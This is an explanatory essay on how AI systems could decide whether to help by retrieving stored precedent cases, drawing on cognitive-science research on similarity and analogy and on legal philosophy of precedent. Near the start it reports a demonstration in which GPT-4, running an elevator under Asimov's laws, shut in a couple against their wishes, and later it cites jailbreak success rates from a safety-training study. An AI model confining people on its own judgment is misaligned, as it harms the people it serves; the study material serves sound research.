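# Surface similarity and morally relevant similarity in retrieving precedent cases for AI decisions

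## How an AI system answers from stored cases

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude must decide, for each prompt, whether to help and how much. Developers guide these decisions mainly through training and written principles. Some researchers want to add a store of cases that people have already judged, with verdicts such as "help" or "refuse". When a new prompt arrives, the system retrieves similar cases and treats their verdicts as reasons to answer the same way. A case used this way is called a precedent. The idea borrows from common law, where courts follow earlier decisions in similar disputes, and from case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI research in which a program solves a problem by finding a similar solved one and adapting its solution.

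Answering from stored cases works only if the search finds cases that are alike in morally relevant features, but most search methods measure similarity of wording and topic. They can therefore retrieve a case that shares a topic and most of its words with the new prompt but deserves the opposite answer, and miss one that has hardly a word in common with it but deserves the same answer.

### Why cases as well as principles

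The best-known way of guiding a model by written principles is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows how much interpretation such a list leaves to the model. Under a rule to minimise harm, a model could count only physical injury, or emotional and reputational harm as well, and could switch between the two unpredictably. In one demonstration, GPT-4 ran an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. After a passenger told it about a lockdown against a deadly virus, the model shut in a couple who wanted to go to the lobby. It later let them out under the same laws, reasoning that by then confinement risked doing more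 harm than good.

Lawyers have long faced this problem. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it excludes a pushchair, or an ambulance on its way to a heart attack. Further definitions only add more words that are unclear in the same way. On Hart's account, courts fill the gap by deciding disputes, and each decision narrows the readings open to the next court. A chatbot's rules are usually vaguer than the park's. For example, the University of Washington team that proposed case repositories asks on its project site what it means for a chatbot to be "harmless" when people use it for online therapy.

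Cases also have a political appeal, an idea Caputo takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People who disagree about principles can often agree about a case. Two people may agree that a chatbot should refuse a certain request but disagree about why. A store of such agreements might leave more room for minority views than a list of principles chosen by majority vote.

Principles are still useful, and the Washington team wants cases to supplement constitutions rather than replace them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, January 2026) lists case repositories among the ways of adapting legal reasoning to the design of AI systems.

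### How people build a store

A stored case consists of a description of a situation and the verdict on it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses customer-service cases, in which the description is a short fact sheet about a refund, warranty or claim request and the verdict is one line, either "approve" or "deny".

For a chatbot, the verdict can be a choice among several types of response. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses five: a content-policy warning, a refusal that refers the user to a professional, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. A complete entry in the repository pairs a user's question with people's judgment of which responses suit it.

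The researchers tried their procedure on requests for legal advice, starting with 33 seed cases, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a popular mobile game company that sells user data and runs ads asks what the company's legal strategy should include. In August 2023 the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, three or four at a time. The experts looked at seed cases alongside the five types of response, chose the types they would be content for a member of the public to receive, and explained which considerations determined their choice. The researchers call these considerations key dimensions. For the game company, they included whether any users are minors, what kind of data the company collects, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

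GPT-4 then created more cases by changing one dimension of a seed case at a time. In one version of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data. In another they collect data without sharing it, and in another they share it with the company. Finally, members of the public rate each response to each case from 1 to 5 for appropriateness and for likely harm to themselves and to others who ask the same question. They can also fix variations that make no sense.

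A store built this way is full of near-copies. The versions of the game company's question share a topic and almost all their circumstances, but they differ in a detail that experts picked because it can change which answer is right. A search by wording should find all the versions easily but have little basis for choosing among them.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) raises a related objection. As Sunstein observed, any two cases are alike and unlike in infinitely many ways, and the repository marks only the dimensions that the invited experts happened to name. The repository offers no general account of which similarities justify applying an earlier verdict to a new case. The Washington team left for future work the question of which cases to retrieve for a new prompt.

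### Retrieval, selection and decision

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose that a chatbot receives prompt T, and that its store contains cases A and B.

- T, the new prompt: "My mother has dementia and gave me power of attorney. How do I get into her online bank account?"
- A, which people judged the chatbot should refuse: "My mother won't tell me what she spends. How do I get into her online bank account without her knowing?"
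- B, which people judged it should help with: "My neighbour is in hospital and asked me to open his post and deal with anything urgent. How should I sort it?"

A power of attorney is a legal authority to act for someone else, so the right verdict on T is presumably to help, for instance by explaining how to get the bank to recognise the document. T and A both involve a mother, a bank account and an almost identical question. But in A the mother is managing for herself, has declined to share the information, and is not supposed to find out. T shares most of what matters with B, because in both cases the owner cannot manage the matter alone, has authorised the person asking, and stands to benefit. B does differ from T in that sorting post is a smaller matter than running a bank account, and the neighbour can still answer questions about what he wants.

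*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) divides the process of deciding from past cases into three steps, and similarity plays a different role in each.

Retrieval searches the whole store and returns a few candidates, whose number, k, is called the retrieval window. Lawyers search with indexes that specialists have built around legally important facts. No ready-made index of that kind exists for chatbot prompts, so Chen and Zhang use embeddings instead. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar content, and the system returns the nearest cases. Similarity is a single score that doesn't take into account what the old verdict was based on. With k set to 1, this search would probably return A for T.

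In the selection step, a relevance judge, who may be a person or a language model, marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applying. Chen and Zhang define a precedent as a case whose circumstances are similar enough to support a similar decision. A case does not apply if some critical aspect differs, so that the argument for the old decision fails in the new case. Such a difference need not change the verdict, since a legal case about a minor may require different arguments from one about an adult and still end the same way. At this step, cases are similar if the reasons for their verdicts are similar, and recognizing this takes judgment. A competent judge would discard A, because the reasons for refusing it were the secrecy and the missing permission.

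The decision step combines the verdicts of the remaining cases. In Chen and Zhang's design, this step makes no new comparisons and relies on the similarities found in earlier steps. Some systems have no separate selection step. In the setting that Yao and colleagues study, the model receives the past cases alongside the written policy and has to weigh the cases' relevance and reach a decision in a single step.

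Because selection comes after retrieval, it can discard A but cannot recover B if retrieval never returned it. A system that judged relevance perfectly but searched poorly would discard A and then decide T without any precedent.

### Four combinations and two errors

Surface similarity is likeness in topic, wording, characters and setting. Morally relevant similarity is likeness in features whose presence or absence bears on the right verdict. What makes a feature relevant is a question for moral philosophy. A stored case can be high or low on either kind of similarity, which gives four combinations. The table shows all four for T, using two more invented cases.

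| | High relevant likeness | Low relevant likeness |
|---|---|---|
| **High surface likeness** | "My father has dementia and I hold his power of attorney. How do I get into his savings account online?" Any reasonable search finds it, and it helps. | Case A. If the system retrieves it, it is a **false match**. |
| **Low surface likeness** | Case B. If the system fails to retrieve it, it is a **missed match**. | "Write a limerick about my cat." The search leaves it out, rightly. |

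A search by wording works as well as a search by moral relevance when the two kinds of similarity agree. The errors come from the other two cells, where they disagree. A false match is a retrieved case that resembles the new one on the surface but differs in a decisive feature. If A gets through selection, the system refuses a carer who has full authority to act. The same resemblance can also cause the opposite error. If the store had held T with the verdict "help" and A had been the new prompt, T would have counted in favour of letting someone into the account of a mother who had not agreed to it.

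A missed match is a stored case that shares the relevant features but isn't retrieved because it looks unrelated. This error is harder to notice, since anyone who reads a record of the retrieved cases can see that A was a poor choice, but only someone who already knows about B can see that it is missing. A larger retrieval window makes B more likely to be retrieved, but it also gives the relevance judge more look-alikes to sort through. This drawback could be serious in a repository of near-copies, because a dozen variations on case A might fill the window before the search reaches B.

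### Other ways of using cases

Some later work does not search for stored cases. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. The variant, case-augmented deliberative alignment, replaces the long rulebook with a brief instruction and some illustrative cases. In training, the model responds to 500 harmful requests. It scores −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without giving reasons and 1 for refusing with reasons, and a penalty keeps it from drifting far from the original model.

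A simpler experiment in the same paper gives the cleanest comparison of cases with rules. The researchers trained models to imitate one kind of reasoning or the other. An automated jailbreak attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded 38.0% of the time after training on rules and 30.5% after training on cases. For another model, Deepthought-8B, the gap was only about one point. The full method reduced the attack's success rate on Llama to 20.4%, from 44.4% before any of this training, and the model also agreed to answer slightly more harmless requests than before (89.1% against 88.0%). But Jin and colleagues did not give a rule-based model the same reinforcement learning, so the larger drop cannot be attributed to the cases alone. A model trained this way does not look up stored cases when it answers, so it cannot retrieve the wrong one, but this also means that no one can look up which cases an answer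 rests on.

*Morality is Contextual* (Freire and Khamassi, 2025) describes a system that groups stored cases by how people judged them, regardless of wording, and then uses a language model to extract the contextual features that explain the grouping. Its predictions match the majority's judgment about 60% of the time, roughly double the rate of a language model that answers directly.

The moral graph in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) stores values instead of the verdicts found in a case repository. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about what an AI should attend to when it answers a contentious question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It condensed each person's replies into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. Participants then read stories in which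 someone moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Each link in the graph means that a majority agreed one value is wiser than another in a particular context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The graph had 85 values and 100 links.

A model relies on similarity again when it uses the graph. In the demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a short description of its context, matched this against the context descriptions in the graph, and took its values from the match. This still compares two pieces of text, but both are now abstract summaries, and the result depends heavily on what the model's summary keeps. If the model summed up T as "managing affairs for someone who can no longer do so", the description would be close to a summary of B. If it wrote "getting into a relative's bank account", T would again be close to A.

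## Surface similarity, structural similarity, and which of them brings a case to mind

Anyone who searches a store for similar cases has to decide in what respects the cases should be similar. In his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (French translation, Goodman, 2020), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we learn nothing from calling two things similar until someone has specified those respects.

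### Goodman's objection

Any two things share some property, so if one shared property is enough to make things similar, everything is similar to everything. Nothing is similar to anything else if similar things must share all their properties. Goodman argues that counting shared properties also fails to separate similar things from dissimilar ones. He treats a property as the set of things that have it. In a world of three objects, any two belong together to exactly two sets: the set of just those two and the set of all three. In a world of n objects, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. By this count, the dementia prompt T from the previous section has as much in common with a request for a limerick as with case B, the neighbour's post.

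Goodman argues that counting only important properties doesn't solve the problem, because importance shifts with the context and with who is asking. He imagines three glasses, two filled with colourless liquid and the third with bright red liquid. The first two look most alike, but the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person should group the first with the third. Specifying how two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but in Goodman's view it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. To say that T and B are similar in that the owner gave permission is just to say that the owner gave permission in both.

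A good reply to the counting argument is that the totals come out equal only because Goodman counts every set of things as a property, however arbitrary. Any two prompts belong to the set containing them and the Eiffel Tower, but nobody comparing them cares about that. Once the context limits the properties to those that matter, some pairs share more than others. Similarity can therefore depend on context without being defective, provided that a theory states exactly how context affects similarity. The word "similar" is also sometimes necessary. T is like A, the secret look into a mother's account, in some ways and like B in others, so we have to weigh several properties against each other to say which it is closer to. Goodman is still right that somebody has to supply the properties and the weights, and this matters for a store of cases.

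He also warned against assuming that a group of similar things all have something in common. For example, one disc could be half red and half blue, a second half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. In the same way, a search could return ten cases, each similar to all the others, whose verdicts share no single reason.

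### Distances and features

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists and philosophers pictured similarity as nearness in a space, where each thing is a point and less similar things are further apart. In such a space, the distance from x to y always equals the distance from y to x, and the direct route from x to z is never longer than the route through y.

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky published evidence that human judgments of similarity break these rules. People say that North Korea is more similar to China than China is to North Korea, but a distance is the same in both directions. The rule about routes fails when things resemble each other in different respects. If A and B both lie very near T in a space, they cannot be far from each other, yet A and B have hardly anything in common.

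Tversky described things by sets of features instead. In his contrast model, the similarity of x to y is

s(x, y) = θ·f(X ∩ Y) − α·f(X − Y) − β·f(Y − X)

Here X and Y are the features of x and y. X ∩ Y contains the features they share, X − Y those that only x has, and Y − X those that only y has. The function f measures how much a set of features stands out, and the non-negative weights θ, α and β set how much these three sets count, in that order. When α is larger than β, the features that only x has count for more than those that only y has. This would explain the judgments about North Korea if people can think of more features that only China has than features that only North Korea has.

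Here is the model at work on the cases from the previous section, with five features for each.

| Case | Topic | Position of the owner |
|---|---|---|
| T | mother; bank account; how to get in | needs help; gave permission |
| A | mother; bank account; how to get in | manages alone; did not agree |
| B | neighbour; post; how to sort it | needs help; gave permission |

Suppose every feature has a weight of 1, θ is 1, and α and β are each ½. T and A share three features and each has two of its own, so their score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. T and B share two and each has three of its own, so their score is 2 − 1½ − 1½ = −1, and A is closer to T. If the features about the owner instead have a weight of 3, the score for T and A falls to 3 − 3 − 3 = −3, and the score for T and B rises to 6 − 1½ − 1½ = 3. B is now much closer, although the cases are the same. The contrast model does not specify which weights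 are right for judging a request, which is a moral question.

Outside such an example, the weight of each feature depends on context. Goodman observed that at an airport, the pilot cares how heavy the bags are and the passenger cares where they are going, so the two would sort the same luggage differently. The weights also depend on what else is being compared. Tversky found that people tend to disregard a feature shared by everything under comparison. They give little weight to "European" when comparing European countries, but notice it once someone adds a country from another continent. Similarly, people comparing cases that all concern a relative's bank account would probably stop noticing the account and look at what differs. Later work by Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner suggests that people even choose some of the features while they are comparing, so nobody can list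 them all beforehand.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors revived the geometrical picture in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), replacing the single space with many, such as one for colour and one for time. The context determines which spaces count and how far to stretch each one. This removes the main objections to treating similarity as distance, but as with Tversky's weights, someone still has to know which respects matter.

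### Relations between the parts

A plain list of features can leave out who did what to whom. "The mother authorised the daughter" and "the daughter authorised the mother" contain the same people and the same act, but only the first would entitle the daughter to see her mother's account. Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon found that people notice such differences relatively slowly. Their participants needed about 700 milliseconds to tell "Helen attracted Jeff" from "Jeff attracted Helen", but could reject a sentence made of entirely new words sooner.

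Gentner, a psychologist at Northwestern University, built her theory of analogy around these relations. It separates three levels at which two situations can match. The objects can have the same attributes, as when both stories feature a bird of prey. The objects can take part in the same kind of event, such as one party attacking another. The events can also be connected in the same way, especially as causes and effects. Gentner calls these connections between events higher-order relations. On her account, a good analogy pairs each part of one situation with one part of the other, and people prefer analogies that carry over a whole connected system of relations.

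Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, use these levels to define types of match, and illustrate them with comparisons to water. "Milk is like water" is a literal similarity, because the two liquids look and behave alike. "Heat is like water" is an analogy, because heat doesn't look like water but flows from hot to cold much as water flows downhill. "The glass tabletop gleamed like water" is a surface match, based on appearance. There are no sharp boundaries between the types.

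Among the invented cases, T is literally similar to the question about a father with dementia, is a surface match with A, and is analogous to B. In these examples, the shared structure happens to be what matters morally, but two situations can share a causal structure that has no bearing on the verdict.

### What comes to mind

In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published the best-known demonstration that people overlook analogies. They used an older puzzle about a patient with an inoperable tumour, in which rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy flesh in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10% of people find this solution unaided. Among participants who first read a story in which soldiers converge on a fort from several sides, about 30% solved the puzzle. With a hint that the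 story might help, about 75% did. Most participants therefore remembered the story well enough to use it, but for many of them the puzzle alone did not bring it to mind, which makes the story a missed match in the terms of the previous section.

Gentner and colleagues tested which kinds of likeness bring a story to mind. In their second experiment, 36 students read 32 short stories, 20 of which mattered for the test. In one, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. The hunter shoots at her and misses. Karla offers some feathers, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A week later the students read 20 new stories, each a counterpart to one of the old ones, and wrote down any old story that came to mind.

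Each new story came in four versions, and every student saw five of each kind. For Karla they were as follows.

- In the literal similarity, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman whose shots have missed, and the sportsman promises to leave eagles alone.
- In the analogy, a small country that makes clever computers survives a badly aimed missile attack, offers to sell computers to the attacker and wins a promise of peace.
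- In the surface match, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for the promise, and the sportsman later kills the eagle with a bolt that carries them.
- In a version that shares only events with the original, the country sells its computers for a promise of peace, and the buyer then attacks it with missiles that the computers guide.

The researchers used synonyms instead of repeating words between old and new stories, so the surface similarity lay more in characters and setting than in exact wording. Other participants rated each pair for soundness, meaning how well someone who knew one story could predict what happens in the other. The table shows the share of old stories that students recalled in each of three experiments, and the average soundness rating, from 1 to 5, in the second experiment.

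| Type of match | Recalled, first experiment | Recalled, second | Recalled, third | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | – | 56% | 62% | 4.41 |
| Surface match | 78% | 53% | 52% | 2.70 |
| Analogy | 44% | 12% | 7% | 4.16 |
| Shared events only | 25% | 9% | – | 2.58 |
| Shared characters and objects only | – | – | 17% | – |

In the second experiment, participants recalled the old story more than four times as often after surface matches as after analogies, although raters thought the analogies were far sounder. Soundness did not correlate with recall across the 80 pairs of stories. Structure did help in the first experiment, where the recall rate was 44% for analogies and 25% for stories that shared only events, but surface likeness helped much more.

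When the researchers asked people directly how similar the stories were, raters gave analogies, which match in structure, 4.09 out of 5 and surface matches 3.40. People who have both stories in front of them call the tale of the two countries more similar to Karla's than the tale of the treacherous sportsman, but the sportsman's tale is the one that reminds them of Karla's. So a developer who asked people which pairs of prompts are most alike would not learn which stored cases those people would think of.

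The surface matches may have prompted recall because their shared events suggested a familiar chain of causes, in which case structural similarity would explain the result. To test this in the third experiment, Gentner and colleagues wrote stories that shared characters and objects with the originals but almost no events. These stories led participants to recall 17% of the originals, compared with 7% for analogies.

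The researchers also tested whether the students had forgotten the plots or never taken them in. A new group read the same stories and, a week later, saw the literal similarity and the surface match for each one side by side and picked the version that better matched the original. Both versions had characters like the original's, so only memory of the plot could help. People chose correctly 82% of the time, so they had stored the structure. Another group chose between the analogy and the version that shared only events, and got 55%, about what guessing would give. This group had presumably stored the plots just as well, but couldn't retrieve them without familiar characters.

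### A model with a cheap filter

Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist who worked on these experiments, helped turn the findings into a program called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". The program searches in two stages (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994).

The first stage has to be fast because it compares the new situation with everything in memory. It reduces each description to a list of counts, which the researchers call a content vector. A description of the solar system might use "cause" twice, "attracts" once and "mass" twice, and one of the atom might use "cause" once, "attracts" once and "mass" twice. The program multiplies the two counts for each term and adds up the products. In the researchers' full example, the sum is 14. Because longer descriptions would otherwise score higher, the program scales every vector to the same length, and the score for the solar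 system and the atom becomes about 0.69. This is their cosine similarity, which is also used to compare text embeddings. The first stage passes on the best match and anything within 10% of its score. It ignores how the terms fit together, so a description in which the sun revolves around the planet would get the same score.

The second stage closely compares the new situation with only the few cases that passed the first, because comparing it with every case in memory would take far too long. It pairs the parts of each case with parts of the new situation, such as sun with nucleus and planet with electron, and looks for the largest consistent set of pairings. Pairings that form a connected system of causes score higher than the same number of scattered ones.

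The researchers tested the program on nine of the story sets, putting all four versions of each story in memory and searching with the original. The filter let through 78% of the literal similarities, 78% of the surface matches and 33% of the analogies. After the second stage, 78%, 44% and 22% remained, the same order as in the human experiments. More surface matches than analogies remained, even though the second stage favors analogies, because the filter had already removed the analogy in two thirds of the searches.

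The two stages correspond to retrieval and selection in the previous section, and the lost analogies are missed matches. The program is limited evidence about human memory. The researchers translated the stories into logical notation by hand, and a filter that counts terms depends heavily on which terms they chose. The program also searched only 36 stories, with no week-long delay in which some could be forgotten.

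The experiments are evidence against the assumption, made by many builders of case-based reasoning programs, that human memory files experiences under abstract headings such as goals and themes. If it did, people should have recalled analogies most easily. But the experiments do not show that it would be a mistake to build an index that works this way.

Gentner and colleagues suggest that people recall matches they themselves think poor because a quick search by appearance usually finds the right memory. Things that look alike tend to behave alike, and an animal that looks like a tiger probably is one. Such a search is less reliable in a repository of near-copies, where similar appearance is a poor guide to the verdict.

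### The case for structure

Some psychologists think these experiments underestimate people's ability to recall cases by structure, because the stories and puzzles had unfamiliar structures. Few people have a ready concept for converging on a target from several sides, but everyone knows what it is to make up an excuse. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2024), in *The role of surface and structural similarities*, also object that the supposed surface match in the Karla stories shares some structure with the original. In both, a bird makes a deal with a hunter to save its life, and only the end differs. This shared structure may explain some of the match's success in bringing the original to mind.

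They tested the idea with video clips. In one version, students in Paris watched six clips and, after a five-minute break, a seventh in which a guest at a birthday party finds a hair on her cake, passes the slice to someone else and takes the last clean piece. One earlier clip showed a student who offers someone a wobbly chair and takes the last good one. Another showed a couple blowing out candles on a cake. Of the 113 participants who recalled exactly one clip, 72% recalled the clip with the matching structure (in this version, the chair) and 19% recalled the couple. When the researchers replaced the structural match with a clip of two students simply sitting down together, 88% of those who recalled one clip recalled the couple. The cake was therefore enough to bring the couple to mind, but participants recalled the structural match more often when it was available. With nine clips instead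 of six, the figures were 82% and 10%. These sets are still small and the delays short compared with Gentner's 32 stories and week-long delay.

Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the "retrieval gap"*, studied people's own memories. They showed 133 students in Geneva five one-sentence anecdotes and asked after each whether it brought a memory to mind. The anecdotes had typical settings. In one, somebody resolves to go to the gym every day and drops out after three days. In another, somebody dislikes a sweater received as a gift but does not say so. Of the 502 memories the students reported, 64% shared both setting and structure with the anecdote, 12% shared only the full structure, and 3% only the setting.

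In the second experiment, the researchers moved the same plots to unusual settings. The resolution was now to knit every day, and the unwanted gift was a pen for university. Few people have a memory that matches such an anecdote in both setting and structure, so most could match only one of the two. Of the 311 memories that 81 students reported, 211 shared the full structure but not the setting, and only 16 shared the setting alone. In the third experiment, another 95 students saw just a label, such as "pretending to like a gift". Memories with the typical setting, such as a gift of clothes, far outnumbered those with the unusual one, such as a gift of school supplies, although most memories had neither. This suggests that people more easily recall the kinds of event they have met more often.

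Students may have few memories of knitting, and Raynal and colleagues accept that this may have reduced the number of surface matches for some anecdotes. But it can hardly explain why the pen anecdote produced no pure surface matches, since students have plenty of memories involving pens and universities. The shortness of the anecdotes is a bigger limitation. Each had about two surface details and a two-part plot, whereas a long message to a chatbot may contain dozens of details that obscure its plot. The researchers expect surface matches to compete better when a description has more objects in it.

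Olguin, Tavernini and colleagues (2022) had earlier reached a less hopeful conclusion in *The effect of surface similarities on the retrieval of analogous daily-life events*. They used a questionnaire to find people who had lived through a particular kind of event, and later tested whether a new situation would remind them of it. A story about a stolen bicycle was more likely to remind people of a stolen vehicle than of a stolen password, even though all three are examples of the familiar category "robbery". A second experiment, on effort that leads to achievement, had the same result.

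The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A stolen vehicle shares both surface and structure with a stolen bicycle, so Olguin and colleagues showed that surface similarity helps when the structure already matches, as the first Geneva experiment also found. This doesn't show that surface similarity outweighs structural similarity when the two compete. However, Olguin and colleagues knew in advance which memory people should recall, so their design is the better guide to how often people miss a relevant case. Raynal and colleagues counted only the memories that people reported, so they cannot say how many good analogies people failed to recall.

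Other results reported in the 2024 paper still favour surface similarity. In work by Máximo Trench and colleagues, stories that shared objects and a few isolated relations with the new story came to mind more often than analogies did, even analogies with familiar structures. Raynal and colleagues answer that those stories still shared some structure with the new one, such as a person who has to pay for repairs and has little money. That may be true, but the answer is almost too convenient, because two realistic stories with enough surface in common will nearly always share some plot as well.

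Surface similarity probably dominates when people lack a ready concept for what is going on, and matters less when they have one. If the store contains the case of the father with dementia, a person considering T would think of that case first and overlook B, which would do no harm because both support the same answer. B is needed when the store has no such case. The Geneva results suggest that someone who sees T as "acting for a person who can't" might then think of B before A.

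### What experts do differently

In 1988, Laura Novick gave expert and novice mathematicians practice problems, some with the same solution as a later problem and some that only looked like it. The experts were more likely than the novices to recall a problem with the right structure. They often recalled the look-alikes first, but rejected them faster than the novices did. In the previous section's terms, expertise improved retrieval and sped up selection.

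Gentner and colleagues think experts retrieve better because they describe every problem in their field with the same set of abstract concepts. Two problems that look different to a novice then share many terms, and even a crude filter that counts shared terms will connect them. Lawyers' indexes of legally important facts may work for the same reason.

People can get some of this benefit without years of training. In *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) gave two cases to 124 management consultants, who averaged about 15 years of work experience. In both cases, negotiators who disagreed about the future signed a contract whose terms depended on what happened. About half of the consultants compared the cases, and the rest studied them one at a time. The researchers then asked for an example of the same principle, preferably from the consultants' own experience.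 Of the 64 who had compared the cases, 35 gave a full example, against 21 of the 60 who had not.

These consultants had stored their memories long before the experiment, so comparing the cases changed what they searched with rather than how the memories were stored. Comparing two cases removes the details that differ and leaves a description of what they share, which fits old memories from other settings better than either case does. But the consultants knew they were looking for an example of a principle, and 19 of those who had compared the cases still found nothing that fitted even partly.

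## What makes a similarity morally relevant

Two situations can have the same plot and still deserve opposite verdicts. Suppose a woman takes her neighbour's car from his drive while he is asleep, has the worn brakes replaced and puts the car back before he wakes. In one version he had asked her to do this, and in another he had told her to leave the car alone. The people, actions, causes and results are the same in both versions, but most people judging her would first want to know whether he had consented.

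Consent is a relation between people, so a structural comparison could include it. But the matching program in the previous section gives more weight to relations that belong to a large connected system, and here consent is connected to nothing else, since the car gets new brakes either way. A structural match measures how much of the causal story two cases share, but its moral relevance depends on which parts of that story give reasons for the verdict.

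### Relevant features

A feature is morally relevant if its presence or absence bears on the right verdict, and decisive if changing it would change the verdict. A relevant feature need not be decisive. In case B, the neighbour's stay in hospital is a reason to help with his post, but the verdict would probably be the same if he were on holiday. In case A, the mother's agreement is presumably decisive.

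Medieval casuists, who reasoned about morality from cases, tried to describe an action completely by asking who did it, to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) explains that the morally relevant features should be somewhere among the answers, but the questions don't show which answers are relevant. The philosopher Bernard Gert made a narrower list of features that bear on whether to allow someone to break a moral rule, including whether the person breaks it intentionally or only knowingly. Philosophers who see no moral difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it would remove that item. Any list specific enough to guide a search for precedents is likely to depend on a position in disputes like this one.

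### The argument from precedent

A system that follows a stored case relies on an argument with two premises:

1. Cases that are alike in all morally relevant respects deserve the same verdict.
2. The new case is like the stored case in all morally relevant respects.
3. Therefore, the new case deserves the same verdict as the stored case.

The first premise comes from the principle of universalizability, which R. M. Hare made central to ethics. The principle is that anyone who judges two apparently similar actions differently must accept that they differ in some relevant way, or admit that the judgments are not moral ones. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) treats this as a point of logic from which nothing substantially moral follows. A person can satisfy the principle by helping with both T and A, by refusing both, or by helping with T and refusing A, provided they can point to a relevant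 difference, such as the power of attorney.

Hardly anyone rejects the premise that relevantly similar cases should be treated alike, because it demands so little. What it requires in practice depends on which similarities count as relevant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* observes, saying that two cases are the same in all relevant respects only raises the question of what makes them relevantly the same.

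Two cases with no morally relevant difference deserve the same verdict, but the stored case may not have received the verdict it deserved. Someone who can find no relevant difference between the cases may therefore decide that the earlier verdict was wrong. Common-law courts often have to follow even mistaken decisions, but fairness is a poor reason for this, because one person's undeserved loss does not justify inflicting the same loss on someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent gives a better reason, which is predictability. When many judges with different outlooks decide cases, following earlier decisions lets people foresee how the courts will treat them. Fairness does support following a precedent when either verdict would have been acceptable, because doing so does not repeat a mistake.

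### Finding the reason for a verdict

Since any two cases differ in endless ways, people test the second premise by asking why the earlier case was decided as it was. Suppose a court has held that a woman does not validly consent to sex with a man who impersonates her husband. Whether this ruling extends to a man who impersonates her boyfriend depends on the court's reason. If the court reasoned that people choose to share physical intimacy with a particular person, the ruling extends to the boyfriend case. If it reasoned that the impostor tricked her into adultery, the ruling does not extend, even though the two cases are obviously very similar.

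The same uncertainty affects case A, where people judged that the chatbot should refuse. If their reason was that the mother had not agreed, their verdict has no bearing on T. But if they thought a chatbot should never explain how to get into someone else's account, it applies to T directly. A store that contains only the prompt and the word "refuse" does not show which reason they had.

Even when the reason for a decision is known, it can be stated more or less generally. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 negligence case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The manufacturer was liable even though she had no contract with it. The reason for that decision could cover only drinks, anything people consume, any article for human use, or anything that can injure people if it is made carelessly. The narrowest version would exclude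 tinned fish, while the widest would include a faulty ladder.

These difficulties have led some theorists to settle for a weaker argument. Walton (2010), in *Similarity, precedent and argument from analogy*, compares several versions. One adds an explicit premise that the similarity is relevant to the conclusion, but Walton finds this premise hard to apply, partly because its meaning is unclear. In the version he develops for case-based reasoning, similarity in a certain respect gives some support for treating two cases alike, though new evidence can defeat the argument. This describes more realistically what a retrieved case contributes, but someone must still decide which respects give support and how much.

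### Whether the case does any work

If we need the reason behind a verdict to know whether a stored case applies, it seems we could apply that reason directly to the new case and do without the stored one. Some legal theorists conclude that lawyers who argue from analogy are not really reasoning.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander raises a further problem with looking for the principle that best fits a whole body of past decisions. If some of those decisions are mistaken, a principle that fits the mistakes must also be mistaken, because a correct one would not support them. It is then unclear why anyone should use that principle instead of judging the new case on its merits. The usual answer is that a principle can keep some authority if it is close to the correct one and explains the existing decisions. This answer is more persuasive in law, where people plan their lives around earlier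 decisions, than for a chatbot whose users have never seen its stored cases.

Sunstein points out that people can agree about a case while disagreeing about principles, and he calls such judgments "incompletely theorized". The same holds for matching one case with another, which suggests a reply to the main objection. One person might match T with B because both owners gave permission, and another because both owners benefit, yet they could still decide T together. A sceptic can answer that each is relying on a different principle. That may be true, but the stored case gives them a common starting point that neither principle could provide.

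People can also recognise a match before they can state any principle. Similarly, native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to name the rule it breaks. Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, use this comparison to show that quick recognition is compatible with underlying rules. But the comparison also weakens the sceptic's objection, since speakers learn their grammar largely from examples. Even if a principle makes a verdict right, people may discover that principle by comparing cases.

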